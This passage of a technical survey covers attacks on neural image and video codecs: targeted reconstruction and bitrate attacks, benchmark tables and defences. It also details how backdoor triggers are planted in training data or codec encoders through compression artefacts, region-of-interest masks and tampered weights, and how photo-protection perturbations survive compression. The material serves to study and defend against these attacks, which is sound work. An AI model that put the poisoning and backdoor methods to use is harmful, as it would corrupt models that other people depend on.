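minimise ‖C(x + δ) − x_target‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

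Researchers attacked three recent codecs, LALIC, DCAE and CCA, and an older one, HiFi-VRIC. They tried to make each of 22 Kodak photographs decode to one of two others.

Ordinary PGD failed, although it works almost perfectly against classifiers. Liang and colleagues explain that, for most possible pictures, a codec returns almost exactly what it receives. In this "identity region", following the gradient just moves each pixel towards the target until the change reaches the allowed limit, so the decoder outputs the source photograph with a slight trace of the target. To get further, the attacker has to find the much smaller "amplification region", where the codec magnifies changes.

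The attack needs large steps to find that region and small steps to stay in it. In one run against LALIC with large steps, the perturbation had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to a direct move towards the target after 17 steps. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.21, which shows that the attack had found a different route, but the steps were too large to refine the result. With steps half as large, the similarity was still 0.74 after 500 steps and the attack remained stuck. Liang and colleagues solved the problem by halving the step size after each fifth of the run.

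With ε = 0.10 (about 25/255) and the longest runs, the decoded pictures matched the target with a PSNR of 23.2 dB for LALIC, 21.9 dB for HiFi-VRIC, 20.1 dB for DCAE and 18.3 dB for CCA. A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical error of about 25 brightness levels, so the decoded picture is a rough copy that keeps the target's overall structure. This ε is also about six times the usual budget of 4/255.

The attack takes between 500 and 40,000 steps per picture, depending on the codec, and Liang and colleagues compare the computation required to that of training a small model. It also makes the compressed files much larger. At ε = 0.08, the bitrate rose from 0.72 to 4.6 bits per pixel for CCA, from 0.11 to 0.99 for DCAE and from 0.11 to 2.6 for LALIC. HiFi-VRIC did not finish encoding within five minutes. A service that rejected unusually large files or slow encodes would probably catch many of these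 pictures. A file-size check would not catch a bitstream collision, because its file is exactly as large as the target's.

### JPEG AI and other codecs compared

Kovalev and colleagues tested three development versions of JPEG AI and several other neural codecs, using six kinds of attack with several objectives. JPEG AI was fairly robust compared with the other codecs, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Some attacks that worked well on the 2020 codec by Cheng and colleagues had little effect on JPEG AI, but attacks that altered only brightness still worked. Perturbations made for one version or bitrate often worked on others, so updating the software may not stop an existing attack.

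These results may overstate JPEG AI's robustness. To simplify the gradient computation, the researchers designed the attacks for its core network and also tested them on the full codec, which adds filters and other tools. An attacker who computed gradients through those tools too might do better.

Many of the same researchers later built a larger benchmark, which Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, describe. It covers ten codec designs in 47 variants, with eight attacks, six objectives and nine defences. They measure damage with VMAF, a quality score from 0 to 100 designed to match viewers' judgements, in two ways:

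magnification = VMAF(x, x') − VMAF(C(x), C(x'))

quality loss = VMAF(x, C(x)) − VMAF(x', C(x'))

Magnification is positive if the two pictures differ more after compression than before. Quality loss measures how much worse the codec reproduces the altered picture than the original. The table gives averages over all attacks and quality settings for two objectives.

| Codec | Magnification, attack on reconstruction | Quality loss, attack on reconstruction | Quality loss, attack on bitrate |
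|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior with serial context | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Scale hyperprior | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues, with attention | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Factorised prior | 4.3 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, high complexity | 7.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| TCM | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| JPEG AI 7.1, base complexity | 9.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| ELIC | 11.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.9 |
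| QRes-VAE | 15.2 | 9.8 | – |
| HiFiC | 15.6 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| CDC | 40.1 | 23.9 | 7.8 |

JPEG AI ranks in the middle on magnification but among the best on quality loss. In version 7.1, the high-complexity setting is the more robust of the two, whereas Kovalev and colleagues found the opposite in earlier versions.

The serial-context codec resists attacks on the reconstruction best, but Bychkov and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues before them, found it the most vulnerable to attacks on bitrate. A codec can therefore look robust if it is tested only against the kind of attack it resists.

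Bychkov and colleagues also report that larger codecs are easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and damage. But size can't be the whole explanation, because adding attention to Cheng and colleagues' codec cut magnification from 13.1 to 4.0. Liu and colleagues found that adding attention also reduced the growth in file size.

They also conclude that stronger compression makes a codec more robust, but this depends on how damage is measured. In their detailed VMAF results, the serial-context codec has a magnification of 3.1 at its lowest bitrate and 2.0 at its highest, and two other codecs show the same pattern.

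Bychkov and colleagues tried two attacks that only queried the codec, using 10,000 queries per picture, and found almost no damage. This resistance offers little protection for a published codec, since an attacker can compute its gradients directly.

### Why realism helps a classifier but not the codec

The three codecs that Bychkov and colleagues call generative (CDC, HiFiC and QRes-VAE) have the highest magnification in the table. Yet Räber and colleagues had found that more realistic reconstructions from the same bits made a classifier harder to fool.

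The two results are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Suppose a perturbation makes a realistic decoder produce different leaves on a tree. This changes thousands of pixels, so it succeeds for an attacker who wants a large error. But it barely helps an attacker who wants the classifier to label the tree a bus, because the new leaves still look like leaves.

Measurements on recognisers support this explanation. Bychkov and colleagues gave a ResNet50 pictures that had been attacked to maximise reconstruction error. With HiFiC's three settings, accuracy fell by only 1 to 6 percentage points. For 37 of the 38 codec variants they list, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 3. For the other variant, one setting of QRes-VAE, accuracy fell by 19 points.

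They describe classification as robust to these attacks and object detection as significantly affected, but their figures show a smaller difference between the two. With the same QRes-VAE setting, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell by 17 points. Many other variants gave slightly better detection under attack, so changes of a few points are probably noise.

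The benchmark includes neither CRDR nor MRIC, the codecs that protected classifiers best. HiFiC is the only codec designed for realism that both groups tested, and it gave a classifier only modest protection.

It is also unclear whether generative design causes the vulnerability. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that generative codecs depend on a latent for the whole picture, while the others predict pixels locally. But HiFiC is a hyperprior codec with an added discriminator, and nearly all the codecs in the table decode a latent. A better argument is that QRes-VAE proved more vulnerable than ELIC, which is about the same size, but this is a single pair and the two designs differ in many other ways.

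### Attacks on video codecs

A neural video codec gives an attacker more opportunity, because damage to one frame can spread to later ones. *RoVISQ* attacks such codecs to reduce the quality of a video service. *NetFlick* (2023) attacks them with flickering perturbations, which researchers had already used against video recognition networks.

The encoder predicts from the same damaged frame as the decoder, so it can send a correction. An attack on one frame may therefore increase the bitrate of several later frames while the codec repairs the picture.

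If the codec corrects only part of the damage, the rest carries over to the next frame. If 80% of an error survives in each new frame, 11% of it remains after ten frames. If the networks instead magnify the error by 10% per frame, it is 2.6 times as large after ten. Chen and Ma found that repeated compression damaged a still picture, which suggests that such growth is possible, since a video codec also reuses its own output.

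An independently coded frame stops the error from spreading. With one every 32 frames, a single altered frame could damage about a second of 30-frame-per-second video at most. A recogniser that combines evidence over time could still receive that second of damaged video.

### Hardening a codec

#### Adversarial training

Chen and Ma retrained the hyperprior codec on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. The retrained codec could compress a picture 50 times in succession without the visible damage the original caused, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond the attack used in training. They recommend this method along with the geometric self-ensemble described below.

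Adversarial training uses some of the network's capacity on pictures that rarely occur, so ordinary ones may need more bits. Lu and colleagues warn that such robustness measures may reduce coding efficiency. They made adversarial training an option in TinyLIC so that researchers can measure the trade-off without changing the rest of the codec. Few other codecs seem to offer this option, and Bychkov and colleagues found no publicly available codecs that had been through adversarial training. The 2024 paper on rate-distortion attacks also tests online updating, which adjusts a codec while it is in use.

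#### Transforming the picture before compression

In a geometric self-ensemble, the encoder makes eight versions of the picture by flipping and rotating it. It compresses and decodes each one, reverses the transformation and keeps the version closest to the input. A perturbation designed for one orientation may not work in the others. The file needs only three extra bits to record which version the encoder chose, but the chosen version may be larger than the others. In tests by Bychkov and colleagues, the extra processing took about 200 milliseconds for a Kodak photograph.

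Flipping the picture once takes less than a millisecond, and Bychkov and colleagues report that it works well too. It probably wouldn't work against an attacker who knows about the flip. If the codec always flips the picture, the attacker can flip it first, design the perturbation and flip the result back, which is no harder than attacking the undefended codec. Bychkov and colleagues intended their attacks to take each defence into account, but they explain the flip's success by saying that perturbations don't transfer to the flipped picture, which would only matter if the attacker had ignored the flip.

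Purifying pictures before compression gave the best results by VMAF. DiffPure performed most consistently, while DISCO, a network trained to remove perturbations, did better on average. DiffPure took 307 milliseconds and DISCO took 173. But both permanently alter the picture and can add artefacts, some of which make the file larger. In many cases, the undefended codec still gave a better balance of bitrate and quality, even on attacked pictures. Chen and Ma also rejected resizing pictures and reducing their colour depth, because both methods damage every picture to protect against a rare attack.

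#### Simpler entropy models

Liu and colleagues' results suggest using a factorised prior, with which files grew to at most 2.5 times their normal size under attack. However, even without an attack, the factorised codec needs about 50% more bits than the codec with serial context. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this overhead by adding attention to the transforms of a factorised codec, and report a better trade-off between compression and robustness than existing codecs offer.

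But the factorised codecs were also the ones in which Madden and colleagues always found collisions at low quality. Switching to a simpler entropy model could therefore protect a service's storage while making its signed photographs easier to forge.

As a separate remedy for collisions, Madden and colleagues propose running parts of the codec in half precision, using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. They noticed that their attack failed whenever the graphics card used a less precise number format. Half precision reduced the attack's success rate to zero for all three codecs at the lowest quality setting and did not affect normal operation.

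This doesn't show that the collisions are gone. At around 10,000 bits per file, there are far fewer bitstreams than possible 256×256 pictures, and lower precision does not change how strongly the encoder shrinks differences. Lower precision may only stop the attack from making the last tiny adjustments to the latent. An attacker could try to make those adjustments by searching among nearby pictures instead of following the gradient.

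## What does compression do to tampered training data?

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the pictures that a model learns from, whereas the attacks described so far altered pictures after the recogniser or codec had been trained. Training pictures usually pass through a codec too, and this compression can spoil the attack or be used by the attacker to carry it out.

### How a backdoor works

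Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops at ordinary stop signs but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit of 110. The sticker is a backdoor trigger. To plant it, an attacker adds pictures of stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limits, to the training data. The trained network f then satisfies

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = η(y)

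where T adds the trigger and η gives the label the attacker wants. In an all-to-one attack, η is the same label for every picture. In an all-to-all attack, it is the next label in the list. A clean-label attack changes no labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, and the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that class. Someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

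The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker altered. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that receive the attacker's label.

### Compression artefacts as the trigger

Designing a trigger that people don't notice usually takes skill. Yang and colleagues used compression artefacts as the trigger, which only required saving the poisoned pictures as JPEG or WebP files and leaving the other training pictures in their original format.

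With JPEG and a poisoning rate of 5%, the all-to-one attack succeeded on 99% of pictures from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 100% of those from CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CelebA (celebrity faces). At 1%, success fell to 88% on MNIST but stayed at 99% or more on the others. On CIFAR-10, even a rate of 0.1% (about 50 pictures) gave nearly 100% success at JPEG quality 30. Higher quality settings, which leave fainter artefacts, gave lower success rates. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that poisoned only a tenth of one class also came close to 100% success at quality 30.

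Pictures in one compression format can trigger a backdoor planted with another. Networks that had learned WebP artefacts mislabelled 86% to 100% of JPEG pictures. Networks that had learned JPEG artefacts mislabelled 97% of WebP pictures of traffic signs, but only 41% to 43% of those in the other three collections. Yang and colleagues suggest that WebP's artefacts are fainter and harder to learn, so a network that has learned them also reacts to JPEG's.

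Most photographs are already JPEGs, so a model with this backdoor might give the attacker's label to a large share of ordinary uploads, and its operator would soon notice. The attack did work on CelebA, whose pictures were already JPEGs, so a network can learn to tell one round of compression from two. But ordinary sharing also compresses photographs more than once.

*BppAttack* (2022) uses only one part of lossy compression, colour quantisation, which reduces the number of levels each colour value can take. With 32 levels instead of 256, for example, no value changes by more than about 4, which is hard to see. The attack normally poisons 20% of the training pictures and adds a contrastive training method to make the network respond to the trigger more accurately. The attacker therefore needs more influence over training than someone who only saves files as JPEGs.

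In *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (2024), Duan, Hua and colleagues design a backdoor that is activated by compression. They also observe that ordinary compression can weaken invisible triggers by accident.

### When every picture passes through the same codec

Li, Chen and Chen (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* that most research on invisible triggers leaves out compression. Researchers add a trigger to raw pixels and train on the result, but in practice the whole dataset is usually compressed for storage and transfer before training.

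Compressing every picture with the same codec weakens a trigger made of compression artefacts, because clean pictures then have artefacts too. If C is the shared codec and J is the attacker's JPEG step, the network has to distinguish C(J(x)) from C(x) instead of J(x) from x. Other invisible triggers depend on small changes to pixel values, which the codec's rounding can remove just as it removes adversarial perturbations.

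Li and colleagues tested this by compressing clean and poisoned pictures before training. For the invisible triggers in the first three rows below, they used the serial-context codec of Minnen and colleagues and a ResNet-18 classifier. The table shows attack success in per cent.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (a faint frequency pattern) | 12.5 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
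| WaNet (a slight warp of the picture) | 77.6 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 32.7 |
| JPEG artefacts, as used by Yang and colleagues | 23.2 | – | 30.8 |
| JPEG as a condition, as used by Duan and colleagues | 27.1 | – | 28.6 |

FTrojan's 12.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 is close to no effect. If the test includes pictures from the target class, a network unaffected by the trigger would score about 10%.

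WaNet shifts parts of the picture slightly instead of adding fine texture, which may be why it survived compression best. But the result depends on the classifier, and with MobileNetV2, WaNet succeeded only 16.7% of the time on CIFAR-10.

The last row is a less reliable test of the original attack. Duan and colleagues trained their compression step and the classifier together, whereas Li and colleagues used a fixed JPEG step. The low score therefore shows how well the trigger works when an attacker can only supply data.

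Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss of high frequencies. Removing the high frequencies from triggered test pictures also lowered attack success considerably, which supports the explanation for these triggers. The explanation has stronger support here than for adversarial perturbations, which can be spread almost evenly over all frequencies.

### Triggers that survive compression

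An attacker who controls the encoder can prevent these failures. Many codecs accept a region-of-interest mask, which sets where the encoder uses more bits. The decoder doesn't need the mask, so the resulting file opens normally. Li and colleagues used such masks in two attacks they call reactivation and adaptation.

#### Reactivation

Reactivation keeps an existing trigger and gives more bits to the places where it is most fragile. The mask for a poisoned picture x_p is

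M = Norm( Mean | F⁻¹( h( F(x_p) ) ) | )

F is the Fourier transform, which splits the picture into frequencies, and h keeps only the high ones. Mean averages over the three colours, and Norm scales the result to between 0 and 1.

With ResNet-18, reactivation raised the success rates of the three invisible triggers to between 87% and 99% on all three datasets. The success rates of the two JPEG-based attacks rose to between 94% and 98%. Clean-label attacks recovered less, with one called Narcissus rising from a 17% success rate to 50% on GTSRB.

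The network might learn to recognise the mask. To prevent this, Li and colleagues compressed each clean picture with a mask from a randomly chosen poisoned one. This only partly worked. When they removed the original trigger but kept the mask, the attacks still succeeded 41% to 48% of the time, compared with less than 1% when they removed both. They conclude that reactivation mainly preserves the old trigger, but the mask evidently works as a partial trigger too.

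Reactivation also made files larger. With ELIC, the average FTrojan picture took 1.036 kilobytes instead of 0.789, an increase of 31%.

An attacker can preserve a trigger without masks by computing gradients through the codec when designing the trigger. Li and colleagues did this for the Narcissus attack, using the 2020 codec by Cheng and colleagues, and its success rate on GTSRB rose from 24% to 68%. When the dataset was compressed with ELIC instead, the same trigger succeeded 11% of the time. A dataset owner could therefore have stopped this attack by using a codec the attacker did not expect.

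#### Adaptation

An attacker can adapt by using the compression itself to create the trigger. The attacker encodes poisoned pictures with a checkerboard mask and clean ones with a uniform mask. After decoding, the light squares of the checkerboard keep more fine detail than the dark ones. The attacker adds nothing to the pixels before compression, so the codec has no perturbation to erase.

With 5% of the pictures poisoned, the all-to-one attack succeeded more than 97% of the time in every tested combination of codec, dataset and classifier, including those with ordinary JPEG. At 2%, it still succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Files grew by only about 3%. The attack also worked when the clean training pictures came from elsewhere and the attacker had never compressed them.

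A platform would probably recompress the pictures with its own encoder. Li and colleagues tested this on GTSRB. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for a coarse checkerboard that divides the picture into 2×2 squares and a fine one that divides it into 8×8.

| Second compression | Reactivated FTrojan | Coarse checkerboard | Fine checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
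| JPEG, quality 90 | 25.6 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 17.9 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 10.8 | 79.6 | 73.3 |

A second compression nearly defeats reactivation, because the platform's encoder has no information about which details to protect. The checkerboards are much harder to remove. Compressing at quality 50 weakens them but also lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures by 6 to 9 points.

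The coarse checkerboard survives compression better than the fine one but is easier to detect. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the pictures' frequency spectra. Its average accuracy over clean and poisoned pictures was 87% for the coarse pattern and 71% for the fine one, where guessing gives 50%. A detector trained on the fine pattern was only 61% accurate on the coarse one, so a defender needs to know roughly what to look for.

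Li and colleagues found that two diffusion-based purifiers, SampDetox and ZIP, had limited effect on the checkerboard attack. They suspect this is because the attack adds no noise for a purifier to remove. Fine-tuning the network after training looked more promising.

These attacks assume a lot of access, because the attacker has to encode both the files in the released dataset and, later, the picture that triggers the backdoor. Someone who holds a printed sign in front of a car's camera can't encode the picture, because the car does that itself.

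### Backdoors in the codec itself

An attacker can also plant the backdoor in a neural codec. Yu, Wang and colleagues introduced this attack in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023). The codec compresses ordinary pictures normally but misbehaves when a picture contains the trigger.

Poisoning a codec's training data would be difficult. An attacker can falsify the labels a classifier learns from, but a codec learns to reproduce its input, so it has no separate labels to falsify. Yu and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can change the codec's weights, for example by publishing a tampered model for others to download. Their attack changes only the encoder. A separate network adds the trigger to each picture's DCT coefficients and adapts the trigger to that picture.

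The attacker does most of the computation in advance, when training the trigger network. The trained network can then process any new picture in one pass, whereas attacks on a codec without a backdoor may need thousands of optimisation steps for each picture. One codec can also contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger and purpose, such as inflating the file or ruining the reconstruction.

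Yu and colleagues also attack recognisers that receive the decoded pictures, including those for face recognition and semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The attack doesn't change the recogniser's own weights, so inspecting them would not reveal a backdoor.

A follow-up, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Kot, 2024), tests whether processing an image before compression disables the trigger. It then makes the trigger more resistant to this processing by training in two stages and choosing frequencies that survive it.

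Compression standards offer little protection here, because they specify how a decoder behaves but leave much of the encoder's design open. A tampered encoder can therefore produce valid files that every standard decoder opens. An operator who puts a downloaded neural codec in front of a recogniser as a defence must also trust the codec's source.

### Photographs that models cannot learn from

A photographer who doesn't want a company to train a model on her work can poison her pictures by adding an invisible perturbation before publishing them. Researchers call such pictures unlearnable examples. If compression removes the perturbation, whoever trains on the pictures benefits.

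One of the standard methods, error-minimising noise (EMN), reverses adversarial training by looking for perturbations that lower the loss:

min_θ E[ min_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The perturbation makes each picture so easy to label that the network learns the perturbation instead of the object. The network then labels ordinary pictures poorly because they lack the perturbation.

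Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that most such protections depend on high frequencies. They designed one to survive filtering and compression, and compared it with five others at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures that a classifier labelled correctly after training on protected ones. Lower figures mean better protection. The last three columns combine JPEG with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies.

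| Protection | Unprocessed | Filter only | Filter, JPEG 90 | Filter, JPEG 50 | Filter, JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 86.1 | 82.2 |
| EMN | 16.4 | 23.6 | 25.5 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| LSP | 13.5 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| TUE | 10.0 | 52.2 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| GUE | 13.3 | 42.0 | 43.4 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| PUE | 10.6 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 31.7 | 54.8 |
| FUSE | 9.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 25.4 | 54.6 |

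JPEG adds almost nothing to the filter's effect at quality 90, but at quality 10 it removes practically all of the protection that EMN and LSP provide. Training on those pictures then works about as well as training on unprotected ones compressed the same way. However, compression this strong lowers accuracy from 94.7% to 82.2% even when the training pictures are unprotected.

FUSE survives compression best, but its protection weakens at lower JPEG qualities. Accuracy is close to random guessing, which is 10% here, at qualities 80 and 90. It is about 25% at quality 50, and at quality 10 FUSE protects no better than PUE. Its designers, Cai and colleagues, therefore overstate its robustness when they describe accuracy as close to random guessing across a wide range of qualities.

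#### How FUSE spreads its protection

FUSE trains a small network to generate the perturbations. At each training step, it removes a random band of frequencies from the protected picture, so the remaining bands have to do the work alone. A further term rewards a high spectral entropy:

H(δ) = −Σ P(u,v) log P(u,v)

P(u,v) is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency (u,v), so H is largest when the energy is spread evenly. Another part of the loss makes the low frequencies reproduce the misleading effect of the high ones. The random removal matters most. Without it, a classifier trained on filtered pictures reached 57.4% accuracy instead of 10.1%.

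FUSE also withstood methods designed to remove such protections. D-VAE rebuilds each picture with a variational autoencoder, a model closely related to a neural codec. With D-VAE, accuracy reached between 89% and 92% for four other protections, but only 12% for FUSE. With adversarial training, it reached about 85% for EMN and 11% for FUSE. The most successful method against FUSE, AN-SDA, reached 25%.

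However, none of these methods was designed with FUSE in mind. A company that obtained FUSE's generator could protect its own pictures and then train a network to turn the protected versions back into the originals. The photographer is at a disadvantage because she can't strengthen the protection on copies that others have already downloaded.

FUSE is also much less effective against a pretrained model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned part of a CLIP model on CIFAR-10. It scored 79.2% before fine-tuning, 90.5% after training on clean pictures and 86.2% after training on pictures protected with FUSE. The model still learned from the protected pictures, but less than it did from clean ones.

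#### Private photographs and vision-language models

*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses pretrained models directly. It considers someone who collects a person's photographs from social media, adds captions with names and relationships, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. Anyone can then show the model another photograph of that person and ask who it is. In the paper's tests, LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2 all learned to identify people and infer their relationships from small sets of photographs.

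The protection perturbs each photograph so that the model's representation of it moves away from the original representation, z, and towards −z. Doing this to a whole album puts its pictures in a different region of the representation space from ordinary photographs, so what the model learns from the album doesn't carry over to new pictures of the same person.

To make the perturbation last, Miao and colleagues apply random blurring, noise, resizing, cropping and covering of small areas while they compute it. They report that the protection withstands various kinds of later processing. The transformations they list don't include compression, although social media platforms routinely apply it. Like compression, blurring removes fine detail, so including it should help somewhat, but it doesn't reproduce a codec's rounding.
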